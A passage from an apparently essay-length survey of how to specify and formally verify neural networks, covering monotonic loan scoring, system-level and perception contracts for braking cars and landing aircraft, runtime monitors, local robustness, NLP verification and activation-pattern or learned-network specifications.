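A network might learn the second term from a few high earners who defaulted. The rule holds for most applicants. Once income exceeds both 8 and the debt, each extra unit of income adds 1 through the first term and subtracts ½ through the second, so the score still rises. But the rule fails for someone with a debt of 12. At an income of 8 the score is 0, and at an income of 12 it is −2, because the first term is still zero while the second has grown. A raise of $40,000 has lowered this applicant's score by two points. A bank with few heavily indebted applicants in its records could easily miss this fault in testing. If the precondition limits debt to 8 or less, any income above 8 exceeds the debt,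 so this case can't occur and the verifier can prove the rule.

The rule is still far from a definition of a good lender. A network that gives everyone a score of zero satisfies it, because no applicant ever scores lower than another, but a bank using that network would refuse everyone. So the bank also needs to measure the network's accuracy and compare it with a sensible baseline. If nine in ten past borrowers repaid, a network that approves everyone would satisfy the rule and be right about 90% of those borrowers. The accuracy figure also leaves out the people the bank turned away, because the bank doesn't know whether they would have repaid. Together, the proof and the accuracy figure still rule out a lot, since the proof covers every pair of applicants, however rare, and the accuracy figure excludes networks that are useless on typical applicants.

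Engineers already use monotonicity as a specification elsewhere. Kaulen and colleagues describe problems from Collins Aerospace in which networks estimate a component's remaining life from sensor readings. The properties include monotonicity under shifts of 5% to 20% from a given reading. In 2026 four tools refuted all 50 problems in a set labelled as monotonicity for ACAS Xu. The organisers had not yet received a description of that set, so it is unclear whether those networks should be monotonic. Still, the result suggests that training alone may not produce monotonicity.

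Some fairness rules have the same form. A bank could require that two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex get equal scores. It can guarantee this without a verifier by removing sex from the inputs, but the network might still infer sex from, say, occupation, and the rule doesn't forbid that. Other people take fairness to mean that men and women should have equal approval rates. That requirement concerns everyone who applies, so no single pair of applicants can be a counterexample, and a proof would need a mathematical description of the applicants. A network can meet either requirement and break the other. A verifier can help check whichever one the bank chooses, but it can't determine which one the bank should choose.

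### Speeds, incomes and pixels

The objector can fairly reply that every property so far relies on inputs that already had a meaning before anyone trained a network, such as a distance of 1,500 feet or a person's income. The brightness of a single pixel in a street scene has no such meaning. Brightening it should not change the chance that the picture shows a pedestrian, and no range of pixel values corresponds to "a person straight ahead". On this view, people can specify limited properties only where they already understand much of the task, which is where they need machine learning least.

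Cordeiro and colleagues similarly separate domain-specific properties, which depend on what the data presumably mean, from geometric ones, which don't. Their examples are the ACAS Xu rule about a closing intruder, which is domain-specific, and local robustness, the geometric requirement that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical outputs. The competition's problem sets include both kinds. For the standard image classifiers in the 2025 set, verifiers check whether small changes to a picture alter the label. For electricity grids and aircraft components, where the inputs are physical quantities, they check rules that an engineer would recognise.

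The answer is too strong in one respect, because people can know how two pictures should relate without knowing what any pixel means. If someone mirrors a street scene, every pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Mirroring is an exact operation on pixels, so the rule f(mirror of x) = f(x) is a precise specification, and it concerns the task even though it doesn't define a pedestrian. But rules like this are weak, since a detector that misses every child in both the original picture and its mirror image would pass.

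Meaningful inputs don't guarantee good properties either. The ACAS Xu engineers understood distances and speeds, but 35 networks violated one of their properties in a way that people judged acceptable. The income rule may also have exceptions, since a lender worried about fraud might reasonably lower the score of someone who declares an income that is implausible for their job.

So the objector is largely right about pedestrian detectors, for which this reply offers little beyond geometric rules. But the claim that machine learning is least needed where inputs have meanings is harder to defend. People train networks on meaningful inputs such as loan applications, medical measurements and sensor readings because they know only part of what the right output depends on. That part is enough to write rules worth checking. The remaining gaps can still be serious in industries that need formal approval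 for their systems. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a group that included Airbus, Renault and the French railways, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges, separately from "verifiability".

Even for ACAS Xu, whether the inputs match reality depends on other equipment. The proofs about a closing intruder apply when the network receives a distance of 1,600 feet, whether or not the intruder is 1,600 feet away. If a second network estimated that distance from camera images, the difficulty with pixels would apply to that network, and proving properties of the advisory network could not remove it.

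## Second reply: specify the whole system instead of the learned part

For a network that works from camera images, Seshia and colleagues would specify the whole system that contains it rather than the network itself. For a self-driving car, they would state how far the car must stay from other objects, without using the word "pedestrian". This approach contradicts premise 2 of the objection, that people must supply a precise statement about the network's outputs.

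A requirement of this kind is a system-level specification. It applies to a whole system in its surroundings and doesn't mention the learned part. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write one for an automatic emergency brake, which in slightly simplified notation is:

**G [ moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ ]**

G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula requires the car to be more than Δ away from every object around it whenever it is moving. To check whether a drive met this requirement, an engineer needs a record of positions and speeds, but no definition of a pedestrian.

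The formula still needs work before anyone could use it. A parked car satisfies it, so engineers need a separate requirement that the car makes progress. The formula is also too strict, because the car would violate it if a lorry closed in from behind or a child ran out five metres ahead, too close for any brakes to help. The definition of "object" has to exclude drifting leaves, or the car would stop for them. But engineers can settle most of these questions in terms of metres and seconds.

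This reply only works if the network is part of a larger system. Seshia, Desai and colleagues distinguish networks that handle perception inside a machine from networks that are the whole system, such as one that decides on loan applications. A bank has nothing like the car's position to specify, so it can only specify limited properties of the network, such as monotonicity.

### Assumptions about the world

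Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to achieve, have a standard way of relating a component to its purpose. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to learned systems. The formula comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson:

**D, S ⊢ R**

R is the requirement, the effect people want in the world. S specifies what the system does where it meets the world, and D lists the domain assumptions, the facts about the world the system may rely on. The symbol ⊢ means that D and S together entail R. For the car, R is the minimum distance, S covers when the car brakes, and D includes how well the tyres grip the road. A single component can be treated the same way, with a contract that states what it must deliver, under given assumptions, for the system-level specification to hold.

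Berry points out that D and R are about the real world, so whether the formula holds for an actual system is an empirical question, even though it looks like pure logic. With a learned component, S also depends on training data that may not represent the world.

One of Berry's examples, a stop-sign detector, shows why engineers should start from the system. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and the detector returns 400 images, 190 of which contain one. It has found 95% of the signs, but more than half of the images it returned are false alarms. That is good enough for someone collecting training pictures, because a person can check 400 images much faster than 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same false alarms would cause needless stops and rear-end collisions. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, so engineers can't judge whether it is good enough without considering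 the system that uses it.

### A contract for a braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the command, and the car covers 10 m in that time. It then slows at 8 m/s² and stops after another 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m, for a total of 35 m. To stop at least 2 m short of the obstacle, the car must receive the command while it is at least 37 m away.

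The controller is ordinary code that brakes as soon as the perception network returns a distance of 45 m or less and keeps braking until the car stops. The car therefore meets its requirement if the network never returns more than 45 m for an obstacle 37 m away. This condition is the contract on perception, and it can be stated without referring to pixels.

The contract allows large errors. At 37 m the network can overestimate the distance by 8 m. It can underestimate by any amount, although the car will then brake earlier than it needs to. Mistaking a pedestrian for a postbox doesn't matter as long as the distance is about right, but missing the pedestrian breaks the contract.

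Such a contract still leaves much to be settled. First, a camera that takes 20 pictures a second takes one for every metre the car travels, so there may be no picture at exactly 37 m. The last one before that point could come anywhere between 37 and 38 m, and the contract has to cover that whole range. Second, the calculation assumes a dry road, so the proof, though still valid, doesn't apply in rain. If rain halves the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to slow down instead of 25, and the command must come at 62 m. A controller that waits for a reading of 45 m would then be safe only if the network gave that reading at 62 m.

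For this reason, Seshia and colleagues want the car to rely only on assumptions that it can check efficiently while driving. Ideally, the car could also explain to a human operator why it may be unable to meet its specification. They had extracted such assumptions automatically only in simple cases.

### From scenes to images

The contract is about metres, but the network receives an image. To prove the contract, a verifier would need to know every image that the camera could produce with an obstacle 37 to 38 m ahead. Seshia, Desai and colleagues call the step from a scene to an image "rendering". With f for the network, the contract becomes:

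**for every scene s with an obstacle 37 to 38 m ahead, f(render(s)) ≤ 45.**

Nobody has an exact formula for render(s), which would have to account for the obstacle's clothes, the angle of the sun and the dirt on the lens. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, calls the lack of such a model a central challenge. The objection therefore still applies, but the difficulty is now in specifying the precondition instead of the postcondition. Goodfellow and Papernot had already identified this difficulty with the precondition.

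Specifying the whole system still gives engineers a precise property to test, even if they can't prove that the network satisfies it. They can photograph an obstacle at a measured distance, check exactly whether the network met the contract, and ignore errors that don't affect the braking. In earlier work, Seshia, Desai and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level specification. They describe these constraints only as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

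Santa Cruz and Shoukry built a model of the camera. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes work of this kind as using the geometry of perspective to relate the aircraft's position to the camera's image. The researchers express that relation as a network and join it to the network that flies the plane. Li and colleagues consider the resulting guarantees strong, but say the method takes expertise and is tailored to one application. The method suits a runway, which is flat and has straight edges and known dimensions, but pedestrians have none of these properties.

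Other researchers, including Sydney Katz and colleagues (2022), train a second network, called a generator, to draw the images from the aircraft's position and a few numbers that vary the scene. Joining the generator to the perception network makes one larger network whose inputs are mostly metres and degrees, like those of ACAS Xu, so existing verifiers can in principle analyse it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, object that this approach gives no guarantees. The proof covers only images that the generator can draw, and nobody has shown that these include everything the real camera might see.

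The missing images can matter. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a simulation in which a plane steering by camera ran off the runway. When the researchers covered a runway marking, the plane followed its path. A generator that blurred the marking away could have hidden this failure.

### Describing the errors instead of the images

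A perception contract, as Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois uses the term, avoids modelling images at all. It assigns to each true situation x a set M(x) of outputs that the network may return, and it has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every permitted environment, the network's output in situation x lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any outputs that M allows, the system stays safe.

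In the braking example, M(37 m) is the set of all distances up to 45 m. Correctness depends only on the controller and the physics, so engineers can prove it by conventional methods. If conformance also holds, M is a sound over-approximation of the camera and network together, which means it allows everything they can do and perhaps more. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

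*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) constructs such contracts for an electric vehicle that tracks its lane and a farm robot that follows crop rows. Li and colleagues studied a harder case, an aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2.3 km out. They simulated the aircraft but used the actual perception software.

Their algorithm samples about 40,000 combinations of position and lighting, runs the perception software on each, and fits M so that it contains most of the outputs. It then calculates every path the aircraft could take if perception returned any output that M allows. If any of these paths leave the safe corridor, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards lighting conditions in which perception performs badly, and fits a new M. After 12 rounds, every calculated path stayed inside the corridor.

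Discarding these conditions made sense, since many were very dim or very bright, and in one otherwise normal range the sun's glare hid the runway's features. All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions succeeded, while 8 of 10 in the discarded conditions failed. In a second study, of a racing drone, all 20 flights in the accepted conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 outside them were unsafe.

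However, Li and colleagues proved only that the system is correct if every output lies within M. They measured how often this happens, and in the landing study 92.4% of the sampled outputs lay within M. During the 30 simulated landings, 410 of about 30,000 outputs fell outside, or roughly 14 per landing. So the theorem's condition failed in a typical landing, but the aircraft landed safely all 30 times, probably because one bad estimate does little harm before the next one arrives. One flight left the region that the calculation had predicted, though it stayed in the safe corridor. Thirty successes out of thirty are also weak evidence by aviation standards, since they are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

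Mitra's team can prove that an aircraft is safe only on the condition that its network conforms to the contract. Reports of this research can easily give a stronger impression. Nautilus wrote that the team had proved the safety of lane tracking in cars and of landing systems for aircraft, and that Boeing planned to test the approach on an experimental aircraft. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, which presented a forerunner of the method, Hsieh, Li and colleagues wrote that fully formal verification of perception would probably remain challenging for the foreseeable future.

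Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, derive a stronger result from the condition. They look for contracts under which the aircraft settles onto its intended path instead of merely staying within limits. They use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be, and require this measure to keep falling for every output the contract allows. They can then identify the range of conditions in which a landing system remains stable. The result still assumes that the contract covers the network's real errors.

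### What a taxiing aircraft can tolerate

Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a contract without examining the network. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from a picture of a taxiway how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The system-level specification requires the plane to stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

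They left out the camera and the network and modelled only the controller and the plane's movement. In the coarsest version, the plane was left of the line, near it or right of it, and it pointed left, straight ahead or right. An algorithm then worked backwards from the forbidden situations to find which sequences of network outputs could lead to them. The result was the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, which rules out those sequences and allows all others. The assumption had 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and plane. With 101 positions instead of three, the assumption had 301 states and the model had 92,709, and the calculation took about 82 seconds.

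The assumption allows some wrong answers. Suppose the plane is right of the line and pointing right. The network may return "near the line, pointing right", because the controller will correctly turn left. It must not return "near the line, pointing straight ahead", because the controller would not turn and the plane would leave the taxiway. The researchers' industrial partner has used rules like these to help work out the network's requirements.

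Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, so they turn the assumption into a run-time monitor, a small program that checks each output and aborts the run at the first forbidden sequence. In their model, the plane then never breaks the two limits, whatever the network returns. But the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the plane keeps taxiing, although it rises much more slowly with a more accurate network.

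The guarantee also depends heavily on the model of the plane. The monitor receives the network's outputs but not the plane's true position. It doesn't need the position in the model, because the plane starts on the centre line and follows every command exactly, so the commands alone determine where it is. A real plane can drift, which is why it needs a camera. If the network kept returning "near the line, pointing straight ahead" while a crosswind pushed the plane off the taxiway, this monitor would never react.

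A companion study by the same group, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), estimates how likely the plane is to leave the taxiway. It replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. When the plane was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network estimated "straight ahead" 67.5% of the time, "left" 30.4% and "right" 2.1%. From these rates, software for analysing random processes can calculate the probability of an accident over a given number of steps.

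This method needs no formula for rendering and works for a network of any size. But its result is a probability, which is valid only if the images the system receives in use resemble the 11,108 in the sample. If the sample contains no snow, for example, the table does not account for snow. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but could do so for only four steps within a two-hour time limit.

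### Monitors and backup controllers

The companion study also tested a guard meant to detect unreliable estimates, using rules based on patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany large errors. About 82% of the images passed this check. On those, the network placed the plane in the right one of five position bands 66% of the time, up from 62%, and got the direction right 76% of the time, up from 70%. When an image fails the check, the system takes another picture, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts or switches to a safe state.

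The analysis assumes that every new picture has the same chance of passing, regardless of what happened to the last one. If the limit were three failures, the chance of reaching it on a given reading would be 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But if glare spoiled the first picture, it will probably spoil one taken a moment later, so the real system could abort more often than calculated.

Aborting is reasonable for a taxiing plane because it can stop, but a plane about to land needs something else to take over. In Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which predates the current use of neural networks, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified backup takes control before the system reaches a situation the backup couldn't handle.

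Kuper's clamp can be applied to the whole braking car. The backup could be a radar accurate to within 1 m and a few lines of code that brake whenever the radar reads 38 m or less. An obstacle at 37 m always produces a reading of 38 m or less, so the car stops in time whatever the network returns. In practice the limit would have to be slightly higher to allow for the time between readings. The proof uses facts about the radar and the brakes but none about the network.

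But the radar has to detect every obstacle that matters. If it misses some pedestrians, the proof rests on a false assumption. If it detects them all, the car can avoid hitting them without the network, though it may still need the network to drive smoothly or choose a route. A backup controller is therefore most useful where it is easier to recognise danger than to choose the best action.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a method that still relies on the network but has the controller act on the worst case. The method reverses the perception contract to find which true situations could have produced the current output, then passes the riskiest of these to the controller. For instance, if an output of 50 m could come from an obstacle anywhere between 40 and 55 m away, the car behaves as though the obstacle were 40 m away.

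Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with two standard vision networks. In the other 45, the car crashed or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those safe and increased the average journey time by 2.8%. They also proved that the correction always works if the contract holds. The contract did not hold in the 12 remaining failures, because the set of situations that the correction considered did not include the true one. They had trained another neural network to produce that set, which included the true situation in 91.2% of test cases. They expect any method based on data to have the same problem.

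### Joining two proofs

Even when the network's inputs are a few simple measurements, someone has to join the proof about the network to the proof about the car. Cordeiro and colleagues and Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call the difficulty of doing so the embedding gap. The proof about the car is in physical units such as metres. Engineers usually rescale these before passing them to a network, often to numbers between 0 and 1, and a network verifier works only with the rescaled numbers. The complete argument has three parts:

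1. If the controller has a certain property, stated in metres, the car stays on the road.
2. If a network has a corresponding property in its own rescaled numbers, then the network and the rescaling together have the property in metres.
3. The trained network has the property in its own numbers.

Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step, suit the first part, but nobody has used one alone to verify a network of more than a few hundred units. Specialised network verifiers can handle the third part but not the car's behaviour over time. Neither kind of tool suits the second part. People generally write the property separately for each tool and judge informally that the versions agree.

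Vehicle, a language that Daggitt and colleagues presented in 2025, lets users write the property once, in physical units. Its compiler translates the property for the network verifier Marabou and the theorem prover Agda. It also produces a loss function for training the network to satisfy the property, although training alone doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy it.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide in a changing crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and a sensor gives the car's distance from the centre line to within 0.25 m. A small network receives the current reading x and the previous reading x′, and returns a change c in the car's sideways speed. The contract on the network is:

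**if x and x′ are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then c + 2x − x′ is between −1.25 and 1.25.**

The contract requires the correction c to cancel most of 2x − x′, which is where the car would be next if it kept drifting at the same rate. Let p and p′ be the true positions now and one step ago, and let w be the change in the wind. In the next step the car moves sideways by p − p′, as it did in the last step, and by a further c + w, so its new position is 2p − p′ + c + w.

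Each reading is off by at most 0.25, so 2p − p′ differs from 2x − x′ by at most 0.75. The contract contributes at most 1.25 and the wind at most 1. The new position is therefore at most 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the centre, which is half the width of the road. The same argument applies at every later step, so the car never leaves the road.

The contract is harder to read in the form given to the verifier, because readings from −4 to 4 m are rescaled to numbers from 0 to 1. For example, 3.25 m becomes 0.90625. If a and b are the rescaled readings, the contract's upper limit becomes c + 16a − 8b ≤ 5.25. Hardly anyone would recognise this as a rule about a road, and someone who made a mistake converting the numbers by hand could end up with a valid proof of the wrong property.

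Inputs that aren't naturally numbers cause another problem. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that engineers encode as 0 or 1. Treating the two values as separate cases slows a verifier down, so engineers usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. A verifier can then return a counterexample in which the input is 0.97, which corresponds to no real situation.

Daggitt and colleagues believe their proof is the first complete modular proof of such a system to use both kinds of prover. However, Agda doesn't check the part about the network. It accepts Vehicle's result after confirming that the network file hasn't changed since Vehicle verified it. The proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact. The researchers call the car a toy scenario because a real one would have more complicated physics and other goals, such as reaching a destination.

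They also say Vehicle isn't easy to apply to computer vision. Their car has no camera and receives its position as a number. The proof assumes this number is never wrong by more than 0.25 m. If the number came from a perception network instead, the 0.25 m limit would be a perception contract, and someone would have to show that the network met it.

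## Third reply: make the specification from examples or learned concepts

Showing that a camera network keeps within such a limit requires a description of the images it can receive. Nobody can write that description, but engineers have photographs with measured distances or human-made labels. Supporters of the third reply argue that if people's knowledge of a task lies in examples, the examples can help supply the specification as well as the training. They deny the part of premise 2 that requires people to write the statement without help from training. Li and colleagues already used data this way when they fitted their perception contracts to sampled outputs.

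*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* takes the idea most literally and proposes treating the test data as the requirements specification. For a car that must recognise pedestrians, engineers would first decide what mix of conditions the test pictures should cover, such as 40% fine days and 10% rainy nights. They would then set the accuracy needed in each condition, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians on fine days, and collect pictures to match. Engineers now usually set aside part of their existing data for testing, without knowing how closely it resembles what the car will meet on the road.

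Anyone can test a network against a specification like this, but the specification covers only averages over a finite set of pictures. Verification requires a statement that also covers inputs nobody has collected.

### Local robustness

The usual way to get such a statement is to extend each example to its surroundings by requiring local robustness, so that inputs close to the example get nearly the same output. For a network f and a known input x̂, Cordeiro and colleagues write this requirement as:

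**for all x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.**

The double bars denote distance, ε is the radius of the neighbourhood around x̂, and δ is how far the output may move. For pictures, distance is usually the largest change in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If ε is 0.05, a pixel with brightness 0.30 can take any value from 0.25 to 0.35, and each of the other pixels can also change by up to 0.05. A classifier must normally give the same label throughout the neighbourhood.

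This is an ordinary precondition and postcondition, so existing verifiers can check it. A person only has to label one picture, and the formula extends that label to infinitely many others. The neighbourhoods also stand in for the missing description of realistic inputs.

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network can't learn robustness from data alone, because the formula covers every x near x̂ but the data include almost none of them. They conclude that learned systems need specifications just as hand-written programs do, which is almost the opposite of Leucker's view.

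The argument holds even though engineers often train networks for robustness, because that training requires a partial specification. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small alterations that most increase the network's error and adds the altered pictures to the training set, but someone first has to decide which alterations should leave the answer unchanged. The argument therefore shows that people need to state some property beyond the examples, but it doesn't show that they can state the properties they care about most.

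### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Neighbourhoods can stand in for realistic pictures only if they are wide enough to include new ones. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, checked this on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For one test picture of a 1, the nearest training picture was 0.5294 away. But the network classified an altered version of that training picture, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. A verifier could therefore prove the network correct only within a radius below 0.2 of the training picture, and the test picture lies far outside that radius.

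The same problem affects the whole data set. Even the two most similar pictures in each class were much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition. Geng and colleagues reported that neighbourhoods of the training pictures covered 0% of the test pictures. This is partly because of how distance is measured. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which counts as a distance of 1, though a reader would hardly notice the change.

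Training a network to be robust over larger neighbourhoods is a natural response, but Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) had already found a serious problem with it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied a network with an unusually strong guarantee. For 87% of the test digits, it provably gives the correct label however anyone alters the picture, as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4. Black background can therefore rise to 0.4 and white ink can fade to 0.6, which is enough to draw in a faint stroke or fade an existing one.

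One of the researchers tried to turn each of 50 digits into a different digit by editing it by hand within this limit. They then showed altered and unaltered digits to 40 people. For 88% of the hand-edited pictures, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The network mostly kept its original answers and agreed with the people on only 12% of these pictures. On another 100 pictures, altered by an algorithm, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but the people's labels only 63%.

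The proof about this network was correct, but its specification required the network to keep calling a picture a 3 after someone had turned it into a 5. Training for robustness seems to have made such mistakes more common. Among the pictures that the algorithm successfully turned into another digit within the 0.4 limit, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51%, while five networks built for robustness agreed on between 8% and 27%.

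A smaller radius avoids most of these errors, but no single radius is right for every change. Tramèr and colleagues compare two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch, one with invisible noise added and one with the bird replaced by a pineapple. By a common measure of total change, both are equally far from the original, so a network that gives the same label after every change of that size will give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which smaller changes, of about 0.06 per pixel, made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.

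Perhaps a better measure of distance would put the pineapple further away than the noise. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a measure that always got this right would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because a program could use it to label any picture by finding the nearest labelled example and copying its label. Premise 3 of the objection is therefore correct for this kind of specification, since a neighbourhood that matched meaning exactly would amount to the correct function. Local robustness with a small radius is still a reasonable limited property, but it captures little of what people mean by recognising a digit.

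### Regions that contain no sentences

Neighbourhoods work even less well for language. A classifier usually receives a sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that another program computes from the text. Most points near an embedded sentence don't correspond to any sentence, whereas every point near a picture is still a picture.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how much this matters. One of their classifiers recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, since proposed laws would require the chatbot to answer truthfully. Another recognises medical questions. They drew a box around each relevant training sentence, extending 0.005 in every direction. They then reworded the training sentences automatically and counted how many of the reworded sentences fell inside any box.

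The verifier succeeded on most of the boxes, but the boxes contained almost no new sentences. For medical questions, only 10 of 11,209 rewordings fell inside a box. Casadio and colleagues call results like these "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Boxes ten times wider contained many more sentences, but the verifier succeeded on far fewer of those boxes.

They did better by using examples to choose the shape of the region. They reworded each sentence several times, embedded all the versions, and drew the smallest box that contained them.

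| Region around each sentence | "Are you human?": boxes proved | Rewordings inside | Medical: boxes proved | Rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 in every direction | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| 0.05 in every direction | 1.79% | 38.47% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Smallest box around rewordings | 11.69% | 47.67% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

The proof rates in the first row come from a less precise verifier than the rates in the other two rows, so they may understate how much can be proved. Training the classifiers to resist changes within the reworded regions raised the proportion of proofs further.

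The last row looks better than it is. Its counts include rewordings inside boxes that the verifier failed to prove, and for the chatbot question it failed on nearly nine boxes in ten. Some of the test rewordings also used the same kinds of edit that had shaped the boxes. Automatic rewording can also change the meaning of a sentence. A language model rephrased a user's question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence lies inside a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

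### Patterns inside the network

Geng and colleagues responded to the trouble with neighbourhoods by describing inputs through their effect on the network instead of their pixels. Pictures of the same digit can differ greatly in their pixels and still switch on many of the same units. The method has three steps:

1. Run all the training pictures with a given label through the network, and record which ReLUs are on and which are off.
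2. Keep the units that are on for nearly all of these pictures and the units that are off for nearly all of them, and ignore the rest. The result is an activation pattern.
3. Ask a verifier whether any input that follows the pattern can receive a different label.

Their smallest example is a network with six units that sorts points into two classes. For eight of the ten points in one class, the units were on, off, off, on, off, on. For the other two, the second unit was also on. The pattern for this class therefore ignores the second unit and fixes the other five. In the other class, the fourth unit was always off, so no input can follow both patterns.

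A pattern also makes verification easier, because the verifier no longer has to consider two cases for each ReLU whose state the pattern fixes.

How much a pattern covers depends on what counts as "nearly all". When Geng and colleagues required a unit to behave the same way for every training picture of a 1, the pattern included 1,124 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, but also eight pictures of other digits. This pattern was too loose to exclude every wrong answer, even for small changes to a single picture. When they required only 99% agreement, the pattern fixed more units and included 959 of the test pictures of a 1 (84%) and no pictures of other digits. The verifier proved that every possible image following this second pattern receives the label 1.

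They describe the result as, to some extent, a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in this data set. It is a large improvement on 0%, but the digit 1 is a favourable case because pictures of it resemble each other more than pictures of other digits do. Across all ten digits, the patterns with 99% agreement included 78% of the test pictures, and those with 90% agreement included only 8%.

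Later work has refined the method. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) reports that much smaller sets of units are enough for a proof, and that using them can enlarge the provable region by several orders of magnitude. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications for networks directly from data and measures their quality.

But calling an activation pattern a definition of a digit is misleading, because the pattern depends on the network being checked. Suppose a pedestrian detector has learned to treat people in wheelchairs as bicycles. Pictures of both may then follow the same pattern, and a verifier could prove that every picture following it receives the label "bicycle". The theorem would be true but would not reveal the mistake. Human knowledge enters the method only through the labels on the training pictures.

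Geng and colleagues show one test picture that people had labelled 7 but that the verified pattern assigns to 1. They suggest that such pictures are hard for people too, which may be right, but we can't determine from the pattern whether the label or the pattern is wrong. We can find the network's answer for any one picture by running it. The proof adds that every other picture with the same pattern will get the same answer, which is a kind of robustness over a better-shaped region.

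### A second network as the definition of a stop sign

If the pattern is weak because it comes from the network under test, the definition could come from a different network. Cheng and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2019, when they wanted to prove that an Audi network for suggesting where a car should steer never suggests far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody could express "the road bends to the right" in pixels, so the team trained a small additional network on labelled pictures to recognise it.

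The additional network takes its input from one of the Audi network's last layers rather than from the picture itself, so the verifier has to analyse only the layers after that point and can ignore the millions of units before it. To exclude values that no real picture would produce, the researchers recorded the range of values on training pictures from a stretch of German motorway. A monitor would have to warn whenever a value fell outside that range while the car was driving. Under these conditions, they proved the property. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and they suspected the fault lay in the Audi network.

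Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a general specification language. Their main example is a network f that receives camera pictures and returns commands such as "accelerate" and "decelerate". They consider it extremely hard, if not impossible, to define a stop sign in pixels, so they propose training a separate network g that only recognises stop signs. The specification is then short:

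**for all x, if g(x) = "yes" then f(x) = "decelerate".**

Their tool translates both networks into one large formula, with the same picture x as input to each. It then searches for an x on which g returns "yes" and f returns something other than "decelerate". A verifier can treat the network in the specification like the network being checked, so Xie and colleagues could build the tool on Marabou with only small changes.

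Xie and colleagues tested a simpler property than the one in the driving example: whenever g recognises a certain digit or traffic sign, f must give it the same label. The networks were tiny. For traffic signs, the images were 16 pixels square, f had three layers of 12 units, and g had three layers of 5. The tool proved the property for all the traffic-sign networks, but for digits, every check that finished produced a counterexample. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy the property, and they believe the traffic-sign networks did so because the images were low resolution.

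A learned network can also help with the precondition. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and does so badly when the input is unlike its training data. They required f to be confident only about pictures that the autoencoder reproduced well. Counterexamples found without this restriction were often random noise, but the ones they show with it are much more like digits, and so more useful to an engineer looking for faults.

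The stop-sign formula guarantees that the car brakes whenever g returns "yes", not that it brakes for stop signs. If g never returned "yes", the formula would be true of any f, including one that always accelerates.

### Rules mined from recorded behaviour

Nobody can check g by reading its weights, so researchers who mine specifications have an algorithm produce a formula that people can read. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys methods that do this in linear temporal logic, the usual language for rules about sequences of events. Its operators include G ("at every moment"), which appeared in the braking formula, F ("at some moment from now on"), X ("at the next moment") and U ("until").

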